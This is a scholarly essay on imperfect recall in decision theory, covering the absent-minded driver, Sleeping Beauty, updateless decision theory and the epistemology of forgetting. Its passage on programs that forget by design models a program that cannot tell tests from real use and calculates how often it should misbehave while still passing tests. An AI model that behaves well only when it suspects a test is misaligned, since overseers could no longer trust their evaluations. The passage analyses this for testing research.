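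Joseph Halpern's 1997 reply keeps a single driver but assumes that he reconsiders his plan only when he first comes to an exit. A driver who is reconsidering must therefore be at the first exit. He faces the same choice as he did in the bar, so he again settles on 1/3. Halpern and Pass later used a similar rule for beliefs in their definition of sequential equilibrium.

One could defend this rule by saying that a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that this is his first chance, because he would have changed it at any earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that he should then also draw an inference when he does not want to change his plan. If he confirms the plan whenever he reconsiders it, he may well have confirmed it at the first exit and now be at the second. Milano and Perea object that the example is about the driver's uncertainty over which exit he has reached, and the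 rule removes that uncertainty. The rule makes better sense for a driver who gets a signal at the first exit, as when a passenger asks once whether he is happy with his plan, but that driver knows where he is when he hears the question.

### The case for 5/9

Bart Lipman's reply gives the driver more control. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe this approach, the driver assumes that whatever strategy he picks now, he will also follow at any later exit. The only strategy consistent with this assumption is to exit with probability 5/9. Lipman objects to the idea that there is only one correct way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. He and Ken Binmore both give reasons to think that a strategy other than the best plan can be reasonable.

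Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate the appeal of 5/9 with a computer program that chooses for the driver at each exit. Before it acts, he can type Y to accept its choice or N to replace it with a program that uses some other fixed probability from then on. It seems that a rational program should never give him a reason to type N, and only a program that exits with probability 5/9 meets this condition. Suppose instead that the program exits with probability 1/3 and the replacement exits with probability 2/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any exit he has already passed, he expects 1.6 from Y and 1.8 from N.

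They add that it is easy to devise a test that 5/9 fails, most obviously by asking the driver in the bar which program he would like to install. He should install the one that exits with probability 1/3, because it earns him on average 4/27 more per trip, or about 0.15, than 5/9 does. A driver who uses 5/9 gives up this amount in return for never wanting to change his rule, which adds nothing to his payoff in the problem.

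Most of the replies agree that the driver should exit with probability 1/3, but for different reasons. Each removes the conflict by adding an assumption about what the driver controls or when he can reconsider. Piccione and Rubinstein are not surprised that specific assumptions make the paradox disappear. They regard commitment to the best plan as the obvious norm, but said they were still confused about the paradox after reading all the replies. Binmore thinks the right approach will remain unclear until theorists can model players as algorithms in enough detail to show how they choose.

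### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, concluded that standard methods could not make participants absentminded. They instead tested Gilboa's version, which has a different person at each exit. When participants changed partners repeatedly, they found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the best plan. Pairs who stayed together learned to divide the roles, so that one exited and the other drove on, according to Deck and Sarangi (2006) in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*.

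Neither result is direct evidence about a forgetful individual. Deck and Sarangi point out that each participant was also gambling with a partner's money, which could have changed how willing they were to exit. The fixed pairs reached the arrangement worth 2, which a lone driver cannot use.

Deck and Sarangi tried to make people forget by overloading them. They recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas, who took part on handheld devices in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 rounds, a participant had five seconds to choose "exit" or "stay" on a road map and match a letter. Every map appeared twice, with the first choice applying to the first exit and the second choice to the second. In a memory test afterwards, participants recognised an average of 7.5 maps out of 14, when guessing would have given 7.

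The table shows where participants ended up on four of the maps. On the first two, a driver who planned to stay on the road but did not know which exit he had reached would be tempted to exit. On the other two he would not, because the end of the road is worth more than the average of the two exits.

| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Tempted to exit? | Left at the first exit | Left at the second exit | Stayed to the end |
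|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | yes | 65% | 14% | 22% |
| 2, 5, 3 | yes | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3 | no | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| 2, 5, 4 | no | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The first map is the driver's problem with 1 added to every payoff. On this map, 54% of participants left at the first exit when they chose under pressure, but planned to stay when they later chose a single instruction for both exits. On the second map, 57% did so.

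Deck and Sarangi interpret this as people getting caught in the paradox. The last row of the table is a problem for that interpretation, because nearly two-thirds of participants left at the first exit on a map where the paradox gave them no reason to. They may simply have been trying to get the 5. The comparison between planning and acting is also uneven, because a participant who acted twice could exit once and stay once, while one who planned had to give the same instruction for both exits.

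An experiment in Jena, Germany, removed this difference in 2009. Its 144 students filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and a computer drew a ball at each exit. They first chose one mixture for both exits of a map. In the second stage they made 144 decisions, seeing each map twice and choosing a mixture each time. They had no time limit, but the number of maps and the changing background colours made it hard to remember which maps they had already seen.

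The experiment used ten sets of payoffs with the same conflict as the driver's, in four versions of the procedure. In all 40 comparisons, participants chose a higher probability of exiting when they acted than when they planned, and the difference was statistically significant in 37. In versions that relied on participants' forgetfulness, the average probability of continuing was 69% of what they had planned. It was 85% in versions where the computer randomly decided which of the two choices applied to which exit, so that even participants with perfect memory could not tell.

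Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis predicts a difference in this direction, whereas a driver who held his other choice fixed would have had no reason to depart from the best plan. But their analysis may not fully explain the difference. Some participants also had to guess which exit they were at, and they exited more when they guessed the second, even in the versions where the guess was no better than a coin toss. They seem to have acted partly as if they knew which exit they had reached. The planning stage also always came first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the difference.

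The experiments can test one factual claim in Piccione and Rubinstein's dispute with Aumann and colleagues, that a choice at one exit is evidence about the choice at the other. In Deck and Sarangi's data it was, at least for an observer. On the map with payoffs 1, 5 and 2, 78% of those who exited the first time also exited the second time, compared with 39% of those who had stayed. But these figures compare different people, so they do not show that a person who changed his mind at one exit would also have changed it at the other. A participant who already knew his own habits might also have learned nothing from his choice.

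How often people exit does not settle whether they should, since Aumann and colleagues could accept all these results and say that the participants made a mistake. But on the map closest to the original problem, Deck and Sarangi's participants earned less than they could have. They averaged about 1.8, while staying both times would have earned them 2, and leaving with probability 1/3 at each exit would have averaged about 2.3.

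## Can reasoning from present beliefs be made to agree with the best plan?

The driver's best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, but when he comes to an exit he prefers to leave with probability 2/3. He prefers this because he assumes that he kept to his old plan at any exit he has already passed and will use the new one at any exit still to come. His present beliefs can lead him back to the best plan if he treats past and future exits alike, either by holding his behaviour at the other exit fixed or by supposing that it matches whatever he does now. Each approach works only if he forms his beliefs in a particular way, and combining it with the wrong beliefs leads to a worse plan.

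### Two rules for belief and two for choice

Philosophers usually discuss such beliefs using the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

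"Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because that was the probability on Sunday and she always knew that she would wake at least once. Each answer comes from a general rule:

- **The thirder rule** weights each situation by how often it occurs under the plan. This is the rule behind the driver's probability of 3/5 for the first exit.
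- **The halfer rule** starts from the prior probabilities of whole histories. It leaves out histories in which the agent never reaches the information set, rescales the rest, and divides each history's probability equally among its occasions. The driver always reaches an exit, so he still thinks that he leaves at the first exit on 1/3 of trips and reaches the second on 2/3. He splits the 2/3 between the two exits, which gives the first exit a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

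Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules in 1997. They used the first, but found the second reasonable too and had no firm view about which was right.

The driver also needs a rule for choosing. Under causal decision theory, he considers only what his act would bring about, so he holds his behaviour on all other occasions fixed. Under evidential decision theory, he also considers what his act is evidence for. If he exits with some probability now, that is evidence that he does the same whenever he is in this position. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise definition of this version of evidential choice, in which the agent changes its behaviour throughout the present information set and nowhere else.

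### Four combinations

The previous section showed that causal choice supports the best plan when the driver uses the thirder rule, because exiting and driving on are then worth the same.

Evidential choice supports the same plan when he uses the halfer rule. His probabilities for whole trips are the same as they were in the bar, so he values exiting with probability y at both exits at 1 + 2y − 3y², which is again highest at y = 1/3. His payoff depends only on the whole trip, so how he divides a trip's probability between the exits doesn't matter.

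If the driver combines causal choice with the halfer rule, he expects 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 from exiting and 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 from driving on, so he wants to abandon the best plan. He would be content only with a plan to exit with probability 0.26.

The remaining combination is evidential choice with the thirder rule. If he exits with probability y at both exits, the first exit has probability 1/(2 − y), as before, and the second (1 − y)/(2 − y). The rest of the trip is worth (1 − y)(1 + 3y) from the first exit, which is the same as 1 + 2y − 3y², and 1 + 3y from the second. His expected payoff is

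2(1 − y)(1 + 3y)/(2 − y).

This is highest when 3y² − 12y + 5 = 0, which gives y ≈ 0.47. He now expects about 1.67, compared with 1.6 for exiting with probability 1/3, but his average per trip falls from 1.33 to 1.28. He maximised his average over occasions instead of his average over trips. A trip that ends at the first exit counts once and a longer trip counts twice, so he gives too little weight to the trips that earn nothing and exits too often.

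| Belief rule | Choice rule | Probability of exiting | Value per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| thirder | causal | 1/3 | **1.33** |
| halfer | evidential | 1/3 | **1.33** |
| halfer | causal | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| thirder | evidential | 0.47 | 1.28 |

The first two combinations support the best plan in every problem with a single agent. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to a working paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer and to Piccione and Rubinstein. It holds for the evidential halfer because the agent repeats the planner's calculation for one information set at a time.

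The causal thirder's result follows from the same argument as in the driver's case. If the agent could gain by acting differently on one occasion, adjusting the plan slightly would have improved it. This argument works only with the thirder rule, which weights each occasion by how often it arises, as the planner does.

The choice between these combinations matters only for an absentminded agent. Any other agent reaches each information set at most once, so the two belief rules agree, and so do the two rules for choice.

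### Betting arguments

Many philosophers have tried to settle what Beauty should believe by asking which bets she should accept. Piccione and Rubinstein give an early example, in a problem with the same structure. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer expects to gain 5 cents each time. But if she always accepts, she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents.

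Beauty's loss becomes certain if she also takes a bet on Sunday that wins $1.50 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads, which she should consider fair. Overall, she then loses 40 cents on heads and 50 cents on tails. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004.

These arguments assume that Beauty considers each bet on its own, as a causal decision theorist would. An evidential halfer reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening. She values accepting at 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $2 = −$0.45, so she refuses.

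Briggs (2009) concludes in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. If a bet loses $1 at each tails awakening, Beauty should accept it only if it wins more than $2 on heads, because she will lose twice on tails. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both follow this rule. A causal halfer accepts anything over $1, which is too little. An evidential thirder requires more than $4, because she counts the second tails awakening once in her beliefs and again in her choice.

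Halfers also disagree among themselves. On David Lewis's version, if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should raise her probability for heads to 2/3. She gave heads 1/2 and each of the two tails awakenings 1/4, and has now ruled out one of the latter. She would then accept a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1.50 on tails, although on average it loses 25 cents. Evidential choice can't help her here, because she faces this bet only once however the coin landed. The halfer rule defined above keeps the probability at 1/2, so she refuses. (Philosophers are still arguing about Lewis's version. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to refute it using only principles that its defenders accept, by supposing that Beauty dreams before she wakes.)

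Even with the right version, an evidential halfer can do worse than a causal thirder. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, studies games in which the payoffs from separate awakenings add up and no choice affects a later awakening. He proves that a causal thirder always does as well as possible in these games. The following version of one of his examples shows that an evidential halfer may not.

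A three-sided coin lands on heads, tails or its edge, each with probability 1/3. Beauty wakes once in a green room if it lands on heads, once in a blue room if it lands on tails, and once in each room if it lands on its edge. Each time she wakes, she presses Left or Right. Each press of Left pays 3 if the coin landed on heads or tails, and each press of Right pays 2 if it landed on its edge. Otherwise the press pays nothing. Always pressing Left earns 2 on average, and always pressing Right earns 4/3.

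In the green room, a halfer thinks that heads and edge are equally likely, so Left is worth 3/2. Because she faces the same problem in both rooms, pressing Right here is strong evidence that she also presses Right in the blue room, which would bring her 4 if the coin landed on its edge. She therefore values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2 and wrongly chooses it over Left.

Tewolde and colleagues' definition avoids this result because, under it, a choice counts as evidence only about occasions in the same information set. An evidential decision theorist would have to justify that limit, since a choice can be just as good evidence about a similar situation as about an identical one.

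It is also unclear how much any bet can show about belief. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* notes that Halpern constructed a Dutch book against thirders too, and argues that a halfer can be open to a Dutch book without being irrational.

### Worse plans that also pass

Both of the successful combinations can also confirm a worse plan, if the agent starts with one.

In a game that Conitzer calls Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, without remembering her other choices. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices are the same. Pressing Right now then raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if both are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right. A causal decision theorist therefore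 presses Right every time and gets $100, although she would have gotten $200 by always pressing Left.

This game involves no coin, so halfers and thirders have the same beliefs. Conitzer adds a coin to show that a mistaken belief can increase Beauty's earnings. With probability 99% she plays the same game, and with probability 1% she instead gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she reverses the two probabilities by mistake, she will always press Left and earn more than someone who understands the game. Conitzer concludes that Beauty's earnings are an unreliable guide to whether her beliefs are correct.

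If Beauty can randomise in the original game, her best plan is to press Right about 15% of the time, which is worth about $221. This plan passes the causal thirder's test, as every best plan does. But always pressing Right also passes, and so does pressing Right about 85% of the time, because the test compares what she would get from each button on this occasion, and at 85% the two are equal. Pressing Right 85% of the time is worth only $79, less than any other probability.

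An evidential halfer would reject both of these inferior plans. There is only one information set, so she compares every probability she could use throughout the game, and finds the best one. With two or more information sets, she may miss it. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent chooses between L, C and R:

- C ends the game with nothing.
- R leads to a final choice between X and Y.
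- L leads the agent to make the first choice again, without remembering that it has already made it. This time only R leads to the final choice, and L or C ends the game with nothing.

At the final choice, the agent does not know which route it took. X pays 5 if it chose L and then R, and Y pays 1 if it went straight to R. All other outcomes pay nothing.

| Plan | Value | Passes the causal thirder's test? | Passes the evidential halfer's test? |
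|---|---|---|---|
| toss a coin between L and R, then X | **1.25** | yes | yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| C, then X if asked | 0 | yes | no |

An agent that always chooses C cannot reach the payoff of 5 by changing a single choice, so the causal test gives it no reason to change. An evidential halfer sees that tossing a coin every time it faces the first choice would be better. But an agent that plans to choose R and then Y can do better only by changing its behaviour at both information sets, and neither test covers such a change. The man who hides and looks for his key under the wrong flowerpot has the same difficulty.

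### Choosing a whole policy

The agent could avoid these traps by working out, each time it has to act, which complete plan has the highest ex ante value, and then following that plan's instruction for its present situation. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind, called updateless decision theory. The agent uses its observations to find which instruction applies, but not to change the probabilities it uses to compare plans.

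At any exit, an updateless driver calculates that the best plan for the whole trip is to exit with probability 1/3, and rolls his die. He does not need to know how likely it is that he is at the first exit, so thirders and halfers would give him the same advice.

This method requires the agent to remember the structure of the problem, the payoffs and the original probabilities, including those of events that it now knows did not happen. In the match-nature game, an agent that has seen chance go left must still compare plans as though right had probability 1/2, and it then finds that it should stop for 2. An agent that had replaced its original probabilities as it learned could not make this calculation. The agent doesn't need to remember which plan it chose, unless several tie for best.

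It also needs a fixed starting point for comparing plans. If the agent in the match-nature game compares plans from the moment just after learning that the chance move was left, it will prefer to continue and guess L, which again raises the dispute over whether it can carry out that plan.

Under updateless choice, Maria should depart from her earlier decision in some cases. She reasons as if she had not yet read anything, and asks which policy she should adopt for the case in which her decision and the brochures disagree. The calculation is the same as before, so she should keep to the decision unless the funds are likely enough to have changed places.

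The main objection is that the agent may knowingly accept a loss for the sake of something that did not happen. In a standard example, someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 because it landed tails. Had it landed heads, he would have paid you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. An updateless agent pays, since the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Critics think an agent that knows the coin landed tails has no reason to pay. Defenders reply that an agent that would refuse has a reason to change itself beforehand, or to avoid learning how the coin landed, while an updateless agent has no such reason.

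Problems with predictors also show how closely reasoning from present beliefs can match a policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. The best policy is to take only the closed box. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, because the agent's choice can no longer affect what is in the boxes.

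Suppose, however, that the predictor works by simulating the agent, and that the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. The agent is then in much the same position as the driver. If it gives each possibility probability 1/2, leaving the open box gains it 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average, so causal reasoning now supports the best policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this method to predictors that do not literally simulate anyone. They prove that suitable beliefs make the best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist as long as the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. If the predictor's behaviour can change abruptly, in some cases no reasonable rule for forming beliefs makes the best policy acceptable.

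### Why the best plan is hard to find

An updateless agent has to find the best plan, which can take far more computation than checking a plan it already has. Tewolde and colleagues explain this difficulty by turning logic puzzles into problems for a forgetful agent.

Suppose a puzzle lists many conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". One condition is picked at random, and the agent has to say, one letter at a time, whether each of its three letters is true. After each answer, the agent forgets what it has said and which letters have come up. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. Because the agent knows only which letter the current question is about, a plan without randomisation is a list that marks every letter as true or false. Such a plan is worth 1 only if its list satisfies every condition, and deciding whether such a list exists is a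 classic NP-hard problem.

Tewolde and colleagues also show that the general problem remains hard even if the agent accepts a plan that is only close to the best. It can be hard even with only one information set.

Finding a plan that passes one of the tests is easier than finding the best plan. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), efficient methods can find a plan that passes the causal thirder's test to within a modest margin of error. They can also do this for the evidential halfer's test if the number of actions at each information set is limited. Finding the best plan remains hard even with the same margin of error.

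With several players, there may be no solution in which each player's plan is best given what the others do. In an example from the 2024 paper, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, but forgets her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. The goalkeeper will block the shot if she is predictable, but if she randomises each time, her choices often fail to match, and she would do better to always choose the same side. So whatever the two players do, at least one of them would do better by changing.

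Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that a solution always exists if each player can change only the present action. This is an advantage of the causal approach, though they accept that it can allow unrealistic solutions.

### Programs that forget by design

These models are hard to apply to people, who do not forget according to precise rules, but programmers can specify exactly what a program will forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that must judge how well a person drives but may not store information about that person. They also describe a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the company learns little, so the copies should randomise, as the absentminded driver does.

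Testing is another reason to make a program forget. In their 2026 work on benchmarks, Tewolde and colleagues consider a program that cannot tell a test from real use and does not remember earlier tests. Suppose a tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the program passes, runs a second with probability 4/5. The program gets 0 if it misbehaves in a test. In real use, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well.

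The program's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an average of 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but it passes the causal thirder's test because behaving well on a single occasion would be worth 1.8. Predicting what such a program will do therefore requires knowing how it chooses as well as its goals.

Tewolde and colleagues call the best ex ante plan the most natural objective. It suits a designer who writes a program before it runs and cares about its overall results, or a team that agrees on a plan before its members separate. In practice, they settle for plans that pass the causal test. A commercial solver that can guarantee the best plan finished on only 28% of their 61 problems. For testing problems, it failed on those with more than about 100,000 situations, and for other kinds, on those with more than about 20,000. One version of regret matching found a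 plan that passed the causal test to within a tiny margin on 90% of the problems.

In the results they list where the solver finished, the faster methods found equally good plans. They did worse on one randomly generated problem, where the solver ran out of time with a plan worth 0.69 and the best of them reached 0.65. On a larger testing problem, the solver got no further than 6.41, while the faster methods all reached 8.54. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all their faster methods settle on a plan that can be arbitrarily far below the best.

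## What should one believe after forgetting, and is forgetting itself irrational?

An agent that acts on its present beliefs has to know what those beliefs should be. In a decision tree, it can work them out from its plan and the probabilities of chance events. Outside decision trees, philosophers usually start from a person's earlier beliefs and ask how she should revise them as she gains evidence. Their standard rule for this doesn't cover losing evidence.

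### Updating on new evidence

The rule is called conditionalization. It applies to credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). When someone learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any claim H should equal her old credence in H given E:

new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) / old credence in E.

Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 50% chance that it will snow tonight, and a 37.5% chance that it will snow and her train will be late. If she learns in the morning that it has snowed, her credence that the train will be late should be 0.375/0.5 = 75%.

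Someone who predictably departs from this rule is open to a Dutch book. Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives an example with figures that fit this case. Suppose that after snow the commuter's credence would be 65% instead of 75%. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets:

- Tonight, she wins $25 if it snows and the train is late, and loses $75 if it snows and the train is on time.
- Also tonight, she wins $5 if it snows and loses $5 if it does not.
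- Tomorrow, but only if it has snowed, she loses $35 if the train is late and wins $65 if it is on time.

She considers each bet fair when the bookmaker offers it, but together the bets cost her $5 whatever happens. He needs no inside information, because she can see whether it has snowed as well as he can.

Years later, the commuter has forgotten whether it snowed that night. She has no new evidence about it, so under conditionalization she should apparently stay certain that it did. Hedden finds this absurd. One could reply that the rule does not apply to forgetting, but then it is only part of an account of how beliefs should change. Learning that she has forgotten would not lower her certainty either. Under conditionalization, evidence can never restore a possibility that has been ruled out, so a credence of 1 can never fall.

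Richard Jeffrey's looser version of the rule lets experience change credences without making anything certain. Hedden points out that one can describe any change of belief, including forgetting, in Jeffrey's terms, but the description does not show which change would be right.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which requires people to defer to the beliefs they expect to have. Someone who is sure that her credence in a claim will be r tomorrow should have credence r in it today. If she is unsure, her credence today should be the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if she knows that opening her blood test results will make her optimistic about her health, she should be optimistic already.

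William Talbott's dinner example from 1991 shows how the reflection principle fails when someone expects to forget. A woman eating spaghetti expects to forget this evening's meal but to remember that she has spaghetti for about one dinner in ten. After she forgets, her credence that she had it tonight will be 10%. By reflection, her credence should be 10% now, even though she is looking at the plate.

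Her future credence will be reasonable given what she knows then, but it is a bad guide now because she currently knows more. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) therefore limits the principle to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs proposes that someone who expects to have credence r should now have credence r − D, where D is how far she expects r to exceed the credence that her present beliefs and future evidence would support. In the dinner case, those beliefs and that evidence support a credence of 1, so D is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and her credence stays at 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1.

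A bookmaker who watches the diner eat could sell her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if she had spaghetti tonight, and buy it back for 20 cents once she has forgotten. She can foresee this 70-cent loss. Briggs denies that such losses show her present beliefs to be inconsistent. Believing a contradiction is a fault, but someone with good evidence that she holds contradictory beliefs should believe that she does, which Briggs calls self-doubt. Similarly, the diner is right to expect that her later beliefs will not follow from her present ones.

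### Two roads to Shangri-La

The diner will forget what she ate, but in a case that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003, someone stops being certain of something even though her memory is accurate and nobody has interfered with it.

The city of Shangri-La admits visitors only if, once inside, they no longer know which road they took. The guardians toss a fair coin and send a traveller by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If she comes by the sea, they replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains as she enters, but if she comes by the mountains, they do nothing. She knows all this in advance.

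Suppose the coin lands heads. On the road, the traveller sees the mountains and is certain of heads. Once inside, she remembers the mountains vividly, but she would have the same apparent memories if she had come by the sea. Her memories are no evidence of which road she took, so Arntzenius and Hedden think her credence in heads should fall to 1/2.

She has learned nothing unexpected at the gate, so under conditionalization she should remain certain. Reflection also gives a bad result, since it would require her to lower her credence to 1/2 while still on the mountain road, where she can foresee having that credence later. Foreseeing this gives her no reason to doubt the mountains in front of her.

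### Can a bookmaker exploit the traveller?

A bookmaker might try to profit from the fall in her credence. Before she leaves, he offers her a fair bet in which she wins 15 cents on heads and loses 15 cents on tails. If the coin lands heads, he meets her on the mountain road and sells her, for 90 cents, a promise to pay $1 on heads. In the city he buys the promise back for 60 cents, more than the 50 cents she now thinks it is worth. If the coin lands tails, he makes no further offers. She loses 15 cents either way.

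This works only if she does not know how he chooses his customers. He makes the second offer only to mountain travellers, so if she knew this, she could infer from the offer which road she had taken, and she would keep the promise. Otherwise, he profits because he knows which road she took and she does not. Anyone with inside information can win money this way from a perfectly rational customer.

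To avoid revealing the road, he would have to make the same offers to everyone. On the road, sea travellers would refuse to buy the promise because they are certain of tails. In the city, every traveller would accept 60 cents in return for owing $1 on heads, which has the same effect as selling the promise back. (The guardians would also have to give sea travellers a false memory of buying the promise, or remembering the purchase would reveal the road.)

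| Who gets the later offers? | Traveller's result on heads | Traveller's result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| only mountain travellers | −15 cents | −15 cents |
| everyone | −15 cents | +45 cents |

No other set of bets would guarantee him a profit if his offers in the city were the same for everyone. On the road, the traveller knows how the coin landed and never accepts a losing bet. Before she leaves and after she arrives, she accepts only bets that at least break even on average over heads and tails. She therefore cannot lose money overall under both heads and tails.

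Hedden objects more generally to Dutch books made up of bets at different times. He compares the person's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects to do better by accepting her bet, though both would prefer that neither had accepted. Two people can lose money together this way without either being irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of one person at two times. This argument also excuses the commuter, who changed her mind for no reason, so it will persuade only those who already doubt that a person's beliefs at different times have to fit together.

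### Starting again from earlier beliefs

The traveller's credence of 1/2 is the one she had before she set out. This suggests a general rule that someone who has forgotten something should return to the credences she had before she learned it and update them on everything she still knows.

Suppose the diner has forgotten that she ate spaghetti but finds a tomato stain on the shirt she wore that evening. Spaghetti leaves such a stain half the time, and her other dinners do so 5% of the time. If she starts again from 10%, her credence that she ate spaghetti should be (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%.

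Reversing the update instead would only partly settle what she should believe. This means finding credences that would turn back into her old ones if she learned about the spaghetti again. Doing so determines what she should believe on the assumption that she had spaghetti, but not how likely it is that she did, so she still needs a starting point from before the meal.

Some philosophers defend diachronic theories, which directly relate a person's attitudes at different times. Hedden mentions Michael Titelbaum's 2013 attempt to cover forgetting with such a theory. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting to van Fraassen's forward-looking one. The diner might reason that there is a 10% chance that she was once certain of having spaghetti and a 90% chance that she was certain of having something else. If she defers to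 her better-informed earlier self, her credence that she had spaghetti should be the weighted average of her possible earlier credences, 10%.

Hedden assumes that there is a single rational set of credences for someone with no evidence. His own rule is that at any moment a person should have the credences that result from updating this set on all her present evidence. The rule does not refer to her earlier beliefs, and it does not matter whether she reached her present evidence by learning, forgetting or both. As long as her evidence only grows, her credences change just as conditionalization requires.

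The assumption of a single starting point is essential because, if several were equally rational, she could switch between them at any time, and a rule about her present evidence alone could not forbid it. In Shangri-La, the fair coin supplies the starting point, but it is much harder to say what someone with no evidence should think about pension funds. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, complains that Hedden's rule amounts to having the credences one ought to have given one's evidence, which he calls good advice but "a little empty". *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the leading attempts to replace diachronic rules with rules about a single moment all fail, though it sketches a new attempt.

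### Should a belief outlive its evidence?

All these rules presuppose that a belief should weaken when the evidence for it is gone. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that it often should not. People should not change their minds in response to information they already considered irrelevant, and certainly not in response to something they knew they would experience.

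In a blog post, Schwarz applies this view to a traveller on the mountain path who can choose, just before entering Shangri-La, how her beliefs will change at the gate. If she wants accurate beliefs, she should plan to stay confident that she came by the mountains. In another post, *What if I went by the Sea?*, he gives the sea traveller similar advice. She knows she will seem to remember mountains whichever way she came, so she should ignore these memories and keep believing that she came by the sea.

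If both travellers can do this, both will be right. But suppose the guardians also replace the sea traveller's belief, so that everyone arrives in the same state of mind, with the same credence c in heads. If we measure error by squared distance from the truth, the average error is ½(1 − c)² + ½c². This is 0.5 if everyone is certain of heads, and it is lowest, at 0.25, when c is 1/2. A mountain traveller at the gate would still prefer certainty, because her calculation ignores the sea travellers. The agent that has seen left in the match-nature game likewise ignores what would have happened after right.

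Schwarz accepts that it matters whether a belief can survive, as an example with three chests shows. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. Someone sees the red chest opened on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If she sees the treasure, an experimenter that night puts her in the state of mind she would have had if the chest had been empty. So wherever the treasure is, by Wednesday she seems to remember two empty chests. Schwarz thinks she should then return to giving each chest probability 1/3. Hedden's rule gives the same answer if apparent memories are her evidence, as they are in his treatment of Shangri-La.

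Some philosophers hold instead that real memories are evidence and false ones are not. On their view, if the treasure is in the red chest, her only evidence is that the green one was empty, so her credence in blue should be 1/2. It should also be 1/2 if the treasure is in the green chest. If it is in the blue chest, both memories are real and her credence should be close to 1. So her credence in blue rises from 1/3 in every case, and this time a bookmaker can exploit her without inside information. On Sunday he sells her, for 66 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the treasure is not in the blue chest. On Wednesday he buys it back for 51 cents, when she thinks it is worth at most 50. She loses 15 cents wherever the treasure is, and she can learn nothing about its location from his offers because they are always the same.

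Schwarz and Hedden therefore disagree mainly about cases where someone could keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. The dispute over revising the plan in the match-nature game similarly depended on whether the agent could keep an intention after forgetting the reason for it.

### Is forgetting irrational?

Hedden considers forgetting unfortunate but not irrational. Someone who forgets loses information, but everyone lacks some information, and lacking it is not a failure of reason. Hedden holds that what a person ought to believe depends on her present mental state, and that her past beliefs matter only through their effects on that state.

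In *Don't Stop Believing*, Carr (2015) objects that this would permit people to throw evidence away. A man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime reads a study that counts against them. He involuntarily discards this evidence, and soon he has no beliefs about the study and is as confident as before. Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality. Yet his beliefs may fit the evidence he has at each moment, so the fault can lie only in how they changed.

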